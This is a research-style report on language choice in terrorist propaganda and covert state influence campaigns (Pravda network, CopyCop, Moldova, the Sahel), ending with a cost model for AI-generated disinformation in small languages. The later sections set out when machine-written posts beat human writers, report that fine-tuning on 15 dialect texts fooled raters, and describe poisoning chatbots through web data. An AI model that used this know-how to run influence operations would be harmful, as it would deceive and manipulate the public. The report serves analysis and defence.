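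The best evidence on whom the branch wants to reach comes from its recordings. For Centre for Information Resilience's *Call(s) to Jihad* (2025), researchers collected 939 songs, lectures, podcasts and other audio items that the branch and its supporters had shared during 2024 on Telegram and two smaller apps. All but four were in these languages:

| Language | Recordings | Hours | Main audience |
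|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 464 | 345 | Afghanistan and Pakistan |
| Tajik | 320 | 136 | Tajikistan, and probably Tajik workers in Russia |
| Persian | 113 | 33 | Afghanistan and Pakistan |
| Uzbek | 38 | 11 | Central Asia, and Uzbek workers in Russia and Turkey |

The Uzbek total is low partly because Al-Azaim's Uzbek staff concentrated on visual material. For audio, they mostly reused recordings by the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an older militant group that joined Islamic State in 2015.

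Speakers adapted their language to their listeners. Tajik lectures used a formal religious style that might suit a seminary, while the podcasts were more colloquial. Some Tajik recordings contained Russian words, which the researchers took as a sign that the recordings were aimed at migrant workers. The Uzbek speakers' dialects were closest to those of the Fergana Valley, though some speakers may have imitated that dialect because it sounds educated. Pashto and Persian recordings attacked the Taliban, while Tajik ones attacked Tajikistan's president and the restrictions on religious life there. An Uzbek podcast called "New Immigrant" interviewed people who said they had recently joined.

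### Recruitment or weak moderation

These details are easier to explain as an effort to recruit Tajik and Uzbek speakers than as an attempt to avoid moderation. Recruitment would require the right dialect, a choice of alphabet and a podcast about the journey to join, none of which a group would need if it only wanted a language that Facebook could not moderate. The Combating Terrorism Center's *From Tajikistan to Moscow and Iran* credits the branch's broad recruitment partly to its use of local languages and grievances, and Borangaziyev (2026), in *ISKP and Central Asia*, still describes migrant networks as one of its main links to the region.

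Islamic State's supporters also publish in languages that platforms moderate comparatively well. GNET lists sixteen pro-Islamic State translation groups that work under one umbrella and together cover 19 languages, including English, French and Spanish as well as Somali, Hausa and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. They seem to be trying to reach as many Muslims as possible. The Buddhist nationalists described earlier probably chose Burmese because of their audience too.

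Recruitment may explain the choice of language, but weak moderation could still play some part. These groups do pay attention to moderation. Islamic State's supporters disguised their videos on Facebook, and the Khorasan branch's English magazine ran a series on online security with advice on avoiding moderation. An organiser with two equally promising audiences might well start with the one that platforms watch less closely. However, the documented responses to enforcement are disguise, replacement accounts and moves to other apps, and the sources describe no group that changed language to escape moderators.

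In 2025, after the branch's attacks in Russia, Iran and Turkey the year before, police arrested its leaders and propagandists in several countries. Two websites that stored and distributed its material went offline, and a social media company acted against its encrypted channels. Basit and Mok (2025), in *Al-Azaim Media Foundation's Future Trajectory Amid Declining Propaganda Output*, report that the branch's Turkish channels stopped and its English magazine missed several issues. ICCT's *Four Years of Voice of Khurasan* (2026) adds that the branch then made its propaganda more local and relied more on closed channels.

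The branch may have retreated from English and Turkish to local languages because moderation was weaker there, or because it had lost staff in Turkey and needed to keep its core supporters. Basit and Mok found that output had declined in several languages, which fits a loss of people and websites better than a deliberate move between languages. They think the outlet could recover, as similar ones have.

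So recruitment better explains which languages these groups use, while weak moderation helps explain how long some of their posts stay online.

### Matching known images and videos

Platforms have one tool against terrorist propaganda that does not depend on language. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a database of digital fingerprints called perceptual hashes. When a member company removes a terrorist image or video, it can add the file's hash, and other members can check new uploads against it. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were the largest platforms contributing in 2022. Meta used the same technique on its own services to find copies of the Nigerian video described earlier.

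A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like, so similar images get similar hashes. Suppose a hash has 64 digits, each a one or a zero. A resized copy of an image might differ from the original in three digits, while an unrelated image would differ in about 32. If a platform treats fewer than ten differences as a match, it catches the copy. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but would also match more unrelated images. Software can check videos in the same way by comparing a series of frames.

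Matching uploads against previously identified material works equally well whether the speaker uses Somali, Tajik or English. It cannot recognise live broadcasts, written posts or recordings that nobody has catalogued, however violent they are. A match also does not show why someone posted the file, so a news report that includes a propaganda clip may match too.

If no reviewer understands a Somali video well enough to identify it, no company will add its hash to the database, and every member will miss the copies. Ayad and colleagues could not establish whether members had added al-Shabaab's official videos to the database. Copies stayed on Facebook for years, which suggests that some of the videos were missing from it or that Facebook had not checked its older posts against it.

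The database also depends on which groups count as terrorists. In 2022 Ayad and colleagues described it as covering groups on UN lists. These include al-Shabaab and Islamic State, but a database built around those lists would do less against ethnic nationalist or far-right movements that the UN has not listed.

### AI translation and generated video

Jihadist groups have begun to use AI for propaganda, translation and planning attacks, according to *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか*, a Newsweek Japan article by the researcher Sara Harmouch. The article says Islamic State treats AI as immediately useful, while al-Qaeda takes a longer view. *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026) cites an American think tank's report arguing that AI makes existing terrorist tactics cheaper, faster and easier without creating a new kind of terrorism.

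It is harder to establish how much these groups now use AI to translate. They were multilingual before they could rely on it. Al-Azaim was publishing in Pashto, Tajik, Uzbek and English by mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Islamic State's supporters had organised groups of translators. The dialects and styles in the 2024 recordings also suggest that native or fluent speakers were still doing much of the work. AI translation may mostly save time for a group that already has such speakers. It could matter more for languages that none of a group's members speak.

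AI-generated images and video are better documented. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes younger supporters who use popular AI templates to put jihadist preachers and attackers into dance videos and cartoons. On the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, accounts also posted AI-generated versions of Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's dead leader. Much of this comes from sympathisers rather than the groups' own media offices, and some of it may be too crude to persuade anyone. But a dance video needs little translation, so it can circulate among speakers of many languages. Each new clip is also missing from databases of known videos until somebody finds and adds it.

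## Covert political campaigns by states and hired firms

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes in 47 languages. Its sites look like local news outlets but do no reporting. Software copies posts from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them where necessary and publishes them day and night. The network has no connection with the Russian media outlets called Pravda ("truth").

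Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) supports this link, reporting that early sites displayed TigerWeb's logo and several shared an advertising code with the company's website. TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, was working on a Crimean news aggregator in 2011, and similar sites for Ukrainian and Russian towns followed. The company has also worked for clients with ties to Crimea's Russian-backed government. This is good evidence that TigerWeb runs the network, but it doesn't show who pays for it.

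CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the Pravda network, counted just over 15 million articles on 88 sites between June 2023 and late October 2026 in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026). The EU put sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko in July 2025, with little visible effect. The sites published about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and about 17,300 in the first ten months of 2026.

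### The Irish-language site

The Pravda network started with widely spoken languages. Its German site dates from February 2023, and English, French, Spanish and Polish sites followed in June. Then, in one week in March 2024, the operators launched sites for 19 more EU countries, including Ireland, according to *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024) by the European Digital Media Observatory, which coordinates fact-checkers across the EU.

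Greek and Italian fact-checkers noticed some of the new sites in April, and EDMO then sent its members a questionnaire. The Journal found the Irish-language site that month as part of the same investigation, within about six weeks of its launch. The English and French sites, by contrast, had been running for about eight months when Viginum published its report. Although there was no systematic monitoring in Irish, fact-checkers found the site quickly because they already knew what a Pravda site looked like and were searching for others. An Irish-language site with no sister sites could have gone undetected for much longer.

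Weak moderation is a poor explanation for the network's choice of Irish. The network publishes on its own web domains, where Facebook and YouTube cannot remove anything, so their moderation matters only when somebody shares a link. Reaching Irish speakers is not a convincing explanation either, since virtually all of them read English and the network already had an English site.

The remaining explanation is cost, which is the one Erdocia and Walsh give, and the way the network added other languages supports it. Between December 2024 and January 2025 it launched 28 new sections, including sections in Catalan, Basque, Galician, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic, and a site in Māori, which NZ Herald reported on. The first articles in Catalan, Basque and Galician appeared at the same time and were almost identical translations, according to Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog. An operator who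 had studied each audience would probably have started with different stories for each.

Low cost may explain why a site exists, but not everything its operators later do with it. Thanos Sitistas, a Greek fact-checker who helped uncover the 2024 expansion, thought the Gaelic site had begun to adapt its content for Scottish readers. The network also puts the most effort into large audiences. The general English site and the Spanish, French, German and American editions together account for roughly 40% of its articles.

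Avoiding sanctions is another likely motive. The EU has banned or restricted many Russian state outlets, and DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that TASS, RIA Novosti and RT were among the network's five main sources in March 2026. A site with a new name can publish these outlets' material in countries where they can no longer operate.

### Few readers, and perhaps another audience

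Hardly anyone seems to visit these sites directly. Five of the early ones averaged 31,000 visits in November 2023, or about 1,000 a day, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Pravda network*. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported under 1,000 daily visitors for one site. EDMO's members judged in 2024 that the sites' impact had been very small, and almost non-existent in some countries. Many articles are also badly written. The Georgian-language site publishes more than 100 a day, often with grammatical errors and unnatural phrasing, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*.

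But people can also find the articles through links on other websites. In March 2025 CheckFirst counted over 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia, across 44 language editions. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found that hundreds of other webpages linked to the network, including pages of news outlets and academic institutions. More than 80% of the pages ISD reviewed treated the Pravda article as credible. Such links may bring in some readers, and they can also lead search engines to rate a site as more trustworthy.

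Some researchers think the operators are writing mainly for chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard asked only about false stories already in circulation, so this rate does not measure how often chatbots make errors in ordinary conversations. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers were still finding chatbots that cited Russian propaganda.

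A chatbot can pick up an article through a web search while answering, in which case the developer can block the site, or from its training data, which is harder to correct. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages that many developers use for training. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages, and developers filter the archive before they use it. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles, because most of them were newer than the training data of the large open model it used. The same model could not reproduce articles from Doppelganger's main site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from that site.

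DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models, and points out that its sites give web crawlers lists of their pages. But most commercial news sites also provide such lists to help search engines. TigerWeb was also building automated news sites years before chatbots became popular, so it may have kept using a method it knew. Even if the operators welcome an effect on chatbots, they may not have planned it.

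Leaked documents from a different Russian company provide better evidence of intent. In June 2026 Bloomberg described 73 of them from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under American, British and EU sanctions for its work on Kremlin campaigns. They include plans for websites that would attract search traffic and feed false information to chatbots. For Armenia, the company planned an imitation of Wikipedia with hostile material about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. It set up at least three such sites before a hosting company blocked them. For Germany, it planned about 200,000 webpages. In these plans, the choice of country follows Russian foreign policy rather than weak moderation, and the technical effort goes into search engines and AI.

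Small languages could still be especially exposed. Some researchers, whose work CheckFirst summarises, argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because credible information on some topics is missing. If so, the risk should be greater in a language with few news outlets. DFRLab also expects a stronger effect outside English, but it counted only English articles, so nobody has yet measured this. Erdocia and Walsh also warn that poor machine-translated Irish could end up in the data developers use to build Irish language models, which would harm Irish speakers even if no one believed the propaganda.

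### CopyCop's site in Kiswahili

CopyCop, which some researchers call Storm-1516, runs fake news sites that publish both copied and invented stories. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the cybersecurity company Recorded Future attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The company says that he is very likely supported by a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

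The operators register web domains in batches and fill the sites with real news that a language model has rewritten. This makes each site look established. Most of the sites serve little purpose until the operators need somewhere to publish a fabricated story, which pro-Russian influencers then spread on social media. Of 35 American-themed sites registered in January 2025, only six had carried such a story or attracted any mention on social media by September. The operators apparently check little of the routine material, since some articles still contained the model's remarks about the rewriting task.

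CopyCop set up at least 300 sites in 2025, including 141 aimed at France and 94 at Germany. It also added Turkish, Ukrainian and Kiswahili through a fictional fact-checking organisation called Truefact. The Kiswahili site, Habari Afrika ("Africa News"), went online on 1 July 2025. Recorded Future reported it 11 weeks later, after finding it on a server that also hosted the American-themed sites.

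It is unclear why the operators added Kiswahili. The language has tens of millions of speakers and platforms moderate it poorly, so both the audience and weak moderation are possible reasons. But a language model can produce Kiswahili text for almost nothing, and a single site among 300 looks more like an experiment than a strategy. CopyCop sites rarely have their own social media accounts, so platform moderators would never see most of what the Kiswahili site publishes. The operators also created many sites for France and Germany, whose languages are among the better moderated, which would be strange if they were seeking poorly moderated languages.

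Reports on CopyCop's reach seem to conflict. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network's AI-generated content had not been shared widely on social media. A year later the company wrote that CopyCop's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement. In July 2026 DFRLab and its partners reported that the network's fabricated stories about Armenia had reached millions of social media users. The likely explanation is that hardly anyone reads the rewritten news, while a few made-up scandalous stories spread widely once influencers share them. One was a deepfake video in which a teenage girl accused Pashinyan of sexual abuse. There is no comparable evidence that anyone shared the Kiswahili articles.

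### Moldova

Moldova's official language is Romanian, but many people there use Russian, including most of the Gagauz, a Turkic-speaking minority in the south. On 26 April 2024 the Pravda network registered a Russian-language site for Moldova and similar ones for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Its earlier sites for foreign countries had mostly used the national language. DFRLab thinks the operators wanted to appeal to Russian-speaking minorities.

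By April 2025 the Pravda network had published 244,700 articles for Moldova, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*. That is about one for every ten residents, compared with one for every 170 in France. Output for Moldova jumped on 3 November 2024, the day of its presidential runoff. The sources that the Moldovan articles quoted most were all Telegram channels, probably because Moldova had banned Russian media.

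CopyCop and an allied organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, tried to discredit Moldova's President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A fake article published under a real Romanian journalist's name accused Sandu of embezzling American aid for energy infrastructure. The foundation also published an "investigation" claiming that her party planned to rig the vote. A contributor republished it on an American website, and a French translation appeared on CopyCop's Truefact site. Neither version was likely to persuade Gagauz villagers. A campaign about a country may be aimed partly at foreigners, so its language can't be inferred from the country it targets.

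Another campaign hired Moldovans to post. The BBC reported in September 2025 that an undercover journalist had joined a network that offered participants 3,000 lei (about $170) a month for posts on TikTok and Facebook. The BBC linked the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, and found at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views since January. Moldova has about 2.4 million people, and the network seems to have reached a far larger audience than the Pravda sites. Sandu's party kept its majority, but it might have done better or worse without the campaign, and view counts don't measure how many people changed their vote.

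The audience these campaigns wanted to reach best explains the languages they used. Russian reaches several Moldovan minorities at once, and Romanian reaches the majority. An operator looking mainly for weak moderation would have had good reason to try Gagauz, which has far fewer speakers and much less digital text than either. None of the campaigns described here used it, perhaps because Gagauz speakers already read another language.

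### Mali and the wider Sahel

*Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024), from the US Department of Defense's Africa Center for Strategic Studies, gives a widely quoted count of 189 disinformation campaigns in Africa as of 13 March 2024, 80 of them sponsored by Russia. Since 2018, Russia had aimed 19 campaigns at Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. All three countries have had military coups, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso have begun sponsoring disinformation themselves.

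The center says its total had almost quadrupled since 2022, to 189 campaigns. But in April 2022 it had counted only 23, 16 of them linked to Russia, according to DFRLab's *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023). From that count, the increase was eightfold. Campaigns probably did become more common, but researchers were also looking harder. DFRLab alone had identified nine of the first 23, so a few more research teams could raise the total considerably. The center calls 189 an undercount. As an American defence institution, it may also pay closer attention to Russian campaigns than to Western ones, such as a covert network that Facebook removed in December 2020. The network posted in French and Arabic about Mali and neighbouring countries, and Facebook linked it to people associated with the French military.

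In Niger, for example, networks with ties to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, twice tried to start rumours of a coup before soldiers seized power in July 2023. The networks then celebrated the coup and spread false claims that a West African force was about to invade and that French fighter jets were landing in Senegal to support it. Content about Niger on 45 Telegram channels run by the Russian state or Wagner increased 67-fold in the month after the coup. A coup would increase coverage on any news channel, so the rumours and false claims are better evidence of a campaign, though they do not show that Russia caused the coup.

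The Pravda network launched several sites for French-speaking countries in the Sahel. French is an official or working language in much of the region, but many people there mainly speak other languages, such as Bambara in Mali. Platforms moderate French much better than Bambara, which suggests that the operators were not looking for weak moderation. A better explanation is that using French took little extra work, because the network already translated Russian material into French for readers in France. Its French, Senegalese and Burkinabe sites form a cluster with shared content.

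French also reaches influential people. Schroeder and colleagues cite figures showing that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most common source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. They argue that many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape public debate do have internet access. A false story can therefore reach a village through a radio host who saw it on Facebook. View counts leave out everyone who heard the story offline, so a campaign's reach is hard to measure.

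Video can also reach far more people than the Pravda sites do. DFRLab reported in April 2026 that a Morocco-based YouTube channel had given airtime in French to Russian propagandists under EU sanctions and gained over 10.5 million views. YouTube has plenty of French-speaking moderators, so a lack of language skills is unlikely to explain why the channel stayed online.

The evidence from the Sahel is biased because international researchers are much more likely to read French than Bambara or Fulfulde, and they cannot see most voice messages on WhatsApp. Campaigns in local languages may well exist without appearing in any count.

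### China-linked and commercial campaigns in Asia

In September 2020 Facebook removed a network of 155 accounts, 11 pages and several groups that it traced to people in China's Fujian province. The network posted in Chinese, Filipino and English. Much of the material praised Rodrigo Duterte, then the Philippine president, and supported China's position in the South China Sea. Graphika, which had access to the accounts before the takedown, called the campaign Naval Gazing because of its focus on warships. Graphika traced the Philippine activity back to 2018, so the network had about two years to build an audience. Around 133,000 accounts followed its pages.

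The network also posted in English about American politics, but those posts attracted almost no following. Weaker moderation in Filipino could partly explain why it drew a larger following in the Philippines. But the network had also spent more time on the Philippines, where it could join an existing community of Duterte supporters, many of whom also read English. China's territorial dispute with the Philippines is enough to explain why the network wanted to reach Filipinos.

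Domestic campaigns in the Philippines often rely on marketing firms. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company. The accounts had produced many short comments for TikTok and Facebook praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., some in English and others in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Mixed language is hard for classifiers, but many Filipinos write that way online, so a firm that wanted its comments to look ordinary would have used it anyway. OpenAI, rather than TikTok or Facebook, uncovered the campaign.

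Campaigns can also target very small communities. In April 2026, DFRLab reported that Spamouflage, a long-running network linked to China, had targeted elections for the Tibetan parliament-in-exile. It found that the operation was growing more sophisticated but had limited reach. Exiled Tibetans oppose the Chinese government politically, so a Chinese operator has a strong reason to target them in any language they read.

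### Slow action in Honduras and Azerbaijan

Facebook left some campaigns running for months after discovering them, according to Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at the company until 2020. She disclosed them in an internal memo on her last day. BuzzFeed News reported on the memo, and she later gave documents to The Guardian.

Zhang's job was to find fake engagement, such as likes from accounts that do not represent real people. In 2018 she noticed that the president of Honduras, Juan Orlando Hernández, was receiving a lot of it. Over six weeks that summer, about 59,000 users liked his posts, and more than 78% of them were not real people. Many were Facebook pages. Businesses and public figures normally use pages, but these had names and photographs chosen to make them look like ordinary users. Facebook allows each person only one account but lets an account run many pages. An administrator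 of the president's own page controlled hundreds of the fake ones.

Facebook took about 11 months to act on her report. In July 2019 it removed 181 accounts and 1,488 pages, which it linked to people who managed social media for the Honduran government.

Zhang found thousands of similar pages in Azerbaijan in 2019. They left about 2.1 million comments in 90 days, many of them attacking opposition politicians and independent journalists. Facebook removed the network in October 2020, 14 months after she reported it, and linked it to the youth wing of the ruling party. According to The Guardian, neither Facebook's eastern European policy team nor its Middle Eastern one considered Azerbaijan its responsibility, and none of the operations staff spoke Azerbaijani.

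Language may have contributed to the delay in Azerbaijan, but it cannot explain the delay in Honduras. The Honduran posts were in Spanish, one of Facebook's most widely used languages, and investigators could identify the fake pages by who controlled them. The Guardian's documents cover more than 30 cases in 25 countries. Facebook acted quickly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, and slowly or not at all in Mongolia, Afghanistan, Iraq, Mexico and much of Latin America. The quick cases included countries where people speak Mandarin, Korean and Polish, while many of the slow ones were in Spanish. How important Facebook considered a country therefore seems to predict its response better than the language does.

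Zhang saw only part of Facebook's work, and her cases are not a random sample. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities and said it had removed more than 100 deceptive networks around the world. But it did not deny the long delays in Honduras and Azerbaijan, and it confirmed in its announcements that both networks were linked to the government or ruling party.

Both governments were addressing their own citizens, which is enough to explain their choice of language. They may have benefited from Facebook's low interest in their countries, which hiring more moderators who spoke Spanish or Azerbaijani would not have fixed by itself. In April 2021, about six months after Facebook removed the Azerbaijani network, The Guardian found that the harassment had returned.

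## What generative AI does to the cost of a campaign in a small language

A language model lets an operator publish in a language that none of its staff can write. The savings depend mainly on how much of the text is usable and whether the operator pays someone who knows the language to check it. Models write worse in small languages than in English, and speakers of those languages are harder to hire, so estimates based on large languages may not apply to small ones.

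### An estimate from 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated how much a propagandist could save by having a model write short social media posts. The wages came from news reports on Russian operations. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind a covert campaign around the 2016 US election, advertised jobs that paid up to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 a similar operation, Cyber Front Z, offered a job to a journalist who had applied, at a rate that may have been as low as $1.41 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, while older operations had expected five or six tweets an hour. Within these ranges of pay and output, a human-written post cost $0.44 on average.

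Musser assumed that a person would check every machine-written post before it went out, and that checking was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. That range came from studies of programmers who used AI, because there were no such measurements for propagandists. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, a model saved money once about 25% of its posts were usable, though the threshold could plausibly lie between 12% and 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator who published 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or two-thirds of the cost of writing them.

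These figures describe Russian operations and the models of 2023, but the same reasoning works for any language.

### The cost of one usable post

In a slightly rearranged form, Musser's model compares two costs:

- human-written post = w ÷ h
- machine-written post = (c + w ÷ v) ÷ p + F ÷ N

Here w is the hourly wage, h is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and v is the number a person can check in an hour. Generating a post costs c. The usable share, p, is the proportion of generated posts that the operator can publish, perhaps after a light edit. F is the one-off cost of adapting a model to the language, which the operator spreads over N published posts. The formula divides by p because the operator also pays to generate and check the posts it throws away.

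Suppose a speaker earns $10 an hour and can write 10 posts or check 100. Generating a post costs a tenth of a cent, and the model needs no adaptation. A human-written post then costs $1.00. The cost of a machine-written post depends on the usable share:

| Usable share | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| 90% | $0.11 |
| 50% | $0.20 |
| 25% | $0.40 |
| 10% | $1.01 |
| 5% | $2.02 |

With these numbers, the model saves money when more than about 10% of its posts are usable. Nearly all of the cost is the checker's time, so the threshold is close to h ÷ v. If the checker could review only 50 posts an hour, the threshold would double to about 20%.

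The wage has almost no effect on the threshold, because the same person would do the writing or the checking, but it does affect how much the operator saves. If speakers of a rare language charge $40 an hour, a human-written post costs $4.00 and a machine-written one costs about $0.80 when half are usable. The operator saves about $3.20 per post, compared with $0.80 at a wage of $10 an hour.

The model also increases how much one speaker can produce. A speaker who could write 10 posts an hour can approve 50 usable ones in that time if half of the model's output is good. This may matter more than the savings on wages when an operator can find only one willing speaker of the language. Hiring fewer people also lowers the risk of exposure. Musser's lowest wage figure is available only because Cyber Front Z offered a journalist a job, and the BBC learned about the Moldovan network described earlier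 by getting a reporter into it.

### Why a small audience raises the cost

Adapting a model costs about the same whether the language has 100,000 speakers or 100 million, but a campaign for a small audience has fewer posts to spread that cost over. Musser used $600 as the price of fine-tuning an open model, which anyone can download and run. Spread over 100,000 posts, that adds less than a cent to each one. Over 1,000 posts, it adds $0.60, which raises the cost per post in the example from $0.20 to $0.80. Over 500 posts, it adds $1.20, and paying a person would be cheaper.

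At a wage of $10, adaptation that costs $600 pays for itself after about 750 posts. At $40 it takes only about 190, because each post saves more. Even a campaign in a small language could reach those numbers within weeks, so the $600 would seldom deter anyone. A cost of $50,000 would be a deterrent, because at the $10 wage the operator would need more than 60,000 posts to recover it.

Hiring human writers also involves one-off costs, such as finding and vetting them, which the formula leaves out. These costs are probably highest for a foreign operator who wants to reach a small, close-knit community.

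### What happens when nobody checks the text

An operator with no speaker of the language can publish whatever the model writes. The wage then drops out of the formula, and a usable post costs c ÷ p. That is a fifth of a cent if half of the posts are usable and one cent if a tenth are, so almost any campaign is affordable.

An operator that skips the check also publishes the bad posts. Suppose each bad post does d dollars of damage, for instance by exposing an account that took months to build, and p is the share of posts that are usable. Checking costs $0.10 per post in the example, so skipping it saves money only if the expected damage per post, (1 − p) × d, is less than $0.10. The break-even damage per bad post is $0.20 if half of the posts are usable and $1.00 if 90% are.

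Machine-written text in small languages appears mostly on websites, partly because errors matter less there. A clumsy article on a Pravda site does its operators almost no harm, and the network has left grammatical errors on its Georgian site without apparent consequences. One strange sentence can do much more damage to an account posing as a villager in a local Facebook group. Musser notes that full automation could suit campaigns meant only to distract people, because the quality of each post hardly matters.

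If a platform rarely finds fake accounts in a language, a bad post is less likely to get the operator's account removed, so d is lower. Poor moderation therefore makes unchecked text more attractive, even to an operator who chose the language for its audience. Readers can still notice the mistakes, though they may be the only ones who do.

### A test in a Swiss dialect

All of this depends on how much of the generated text is usable. *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach* (Kucharavy, Seppey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for a very small language. The study tested Walliserdeutsch, a dialect with about 100,000 speakers in the Swiss canton of Valais. Most other German speakers cannot understand it. It has no standard spelling, and speakers can often tell which part of the canton another speaker comes from, so impostors can give themselves away in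 many ways.

The researchers recruited four native speakers of the dialect and four French speakers from the same canton, all employees of one college. The native speakers each wrote three short news stories in the dialect. After a tutorial on how to put example texts in a prompt, both groups tried to generate three more with Llama 2, an open model released in 2023. A French-speaking expert then fine-tuned a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on just 15 texts in the dialect.

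Four native speakers and three of the French speakers rated a random selection of the texts. They scored each text's Walliserdeutsch from 1 to 6 and judged whether a machine or a person wrote it, on a scale from −2 (surely a machine) to +2 (surely a person).

Prompting failed, as native speakers could easily tell the prompted texts from the real ones. Texts prompted by other native speakers scored as badly as those prompted by the French speakers, and one native speaker could not get the model to write a single acceptable story.

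Fine-tuning worked better. Native speakers still gave the expert's texts low marks for language, but two of the four rated them as likely to have been written by a human as genuine ones. The better fakes contained words from standard German and other Swiss dialects, as real Walliserdeutsch writing does, while the worse ones contained nonsensical combinations of words. The French speakers could not reliably tell the fine-tuned texts from real ones.

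This last result suggests that the usable share depends on who reads the text. Kucharavy and colleagues describe a campaign that would publish fake dialect posts alongside French "translations" to turn French speakers against their German-speaking neighbours. The dialect would only need to convince French speakers who cannot read it.

The adaptation was cheap. The researchers asked native speakers to spend no more than about 15 minutes on each story, so 15 texts would take one speaker less than four hours. The fine-tuning ran on a single consumer graphics card. Experts who knew how to do the adaptation were harder to find than the speakers or the hardware.

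With only seven raters, the study can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often. The French speakers barely agreed about which authors were human, so they may have been guessing some of the time. The study did not test whether the texts changed anyone's mind. The models were already dated when the paper came out, and a current one would probably do better.

### How well newer models write small languages

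Better evidence on newer models comes from Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*. They tested the cheaper models of three leading companies (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini) in six Southeast Asian languages. They asked for short texts in three ways. The first was a plain request, and the second added a few examples by a native speaker. The third also added 300 words from a dictionary, with their meanings. Two speakers of each language rated 810 texts for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for 15-word sentences, about the length of a short post:

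| Language | Plain request | With examples | With examples and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

A language model can write Indonesian without extra help, but a plain request for text in Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia, mostly produces text that isn't Hitu. On average, 84% of the words in those texts were missing from the Hitu dictionary. That figure slightly overstates the problem because the dictionary has only 1,347 entries, but speakers also rated the text as bad.

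The dictionary and examples are a real case of F, and F was low. For each language, one native speaker wrote 40 sentences and five paragraphs, and the dictionaries already existed. With both, results in Acehnese rose to roughly the level that Minangkabau reached with examples alone. But the dictionary made results in Vietnamese and Javanese worse. The Javanese dictionary mostly covered the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, while the person who reviewed the texts spoke a different dialect. An operator who bought the wrong dictionary would have the same problem and might not notice it.

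The fluency ratings don't show how much of the output a campaign could use. The sentences were about subjects such as food, pets and travel, and a fluent sentence about pets doesn't show that a model can write a convincing post about a land dispute. Five of the six languages are spoken in Indonesia and share many words with Indonesian, which probably helped the models. But these were economy models, and an operator could pay for better ones.

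Operators can also produce posts by translation, probably the most common method for those who already have material in Russian or English. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had 22 models or model versions translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. Another model then compared the result with the original and deducted points for errors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages. It passed 78.5% of the time on a chain of Kiswahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40% on one of Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

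A chain is harder than a single translation because mistakes accumulate. If the Portuguese and Spanish had caused no errors, and the four steps into and out of Quechua and Guarani had been equally reliable, each of those four steps would have succeeded about 80% of the time. That would be ample for a cheap campaign, but a text can pass through stilted Quechua and return to English with its meaning intact, so the test measures accuracy more than whether a native speaker would believe the text. Informal writing, which includes most social media posts, was the hardest category. Across all the models, 31% of informal texts passed, compared with 53% of texts overall.

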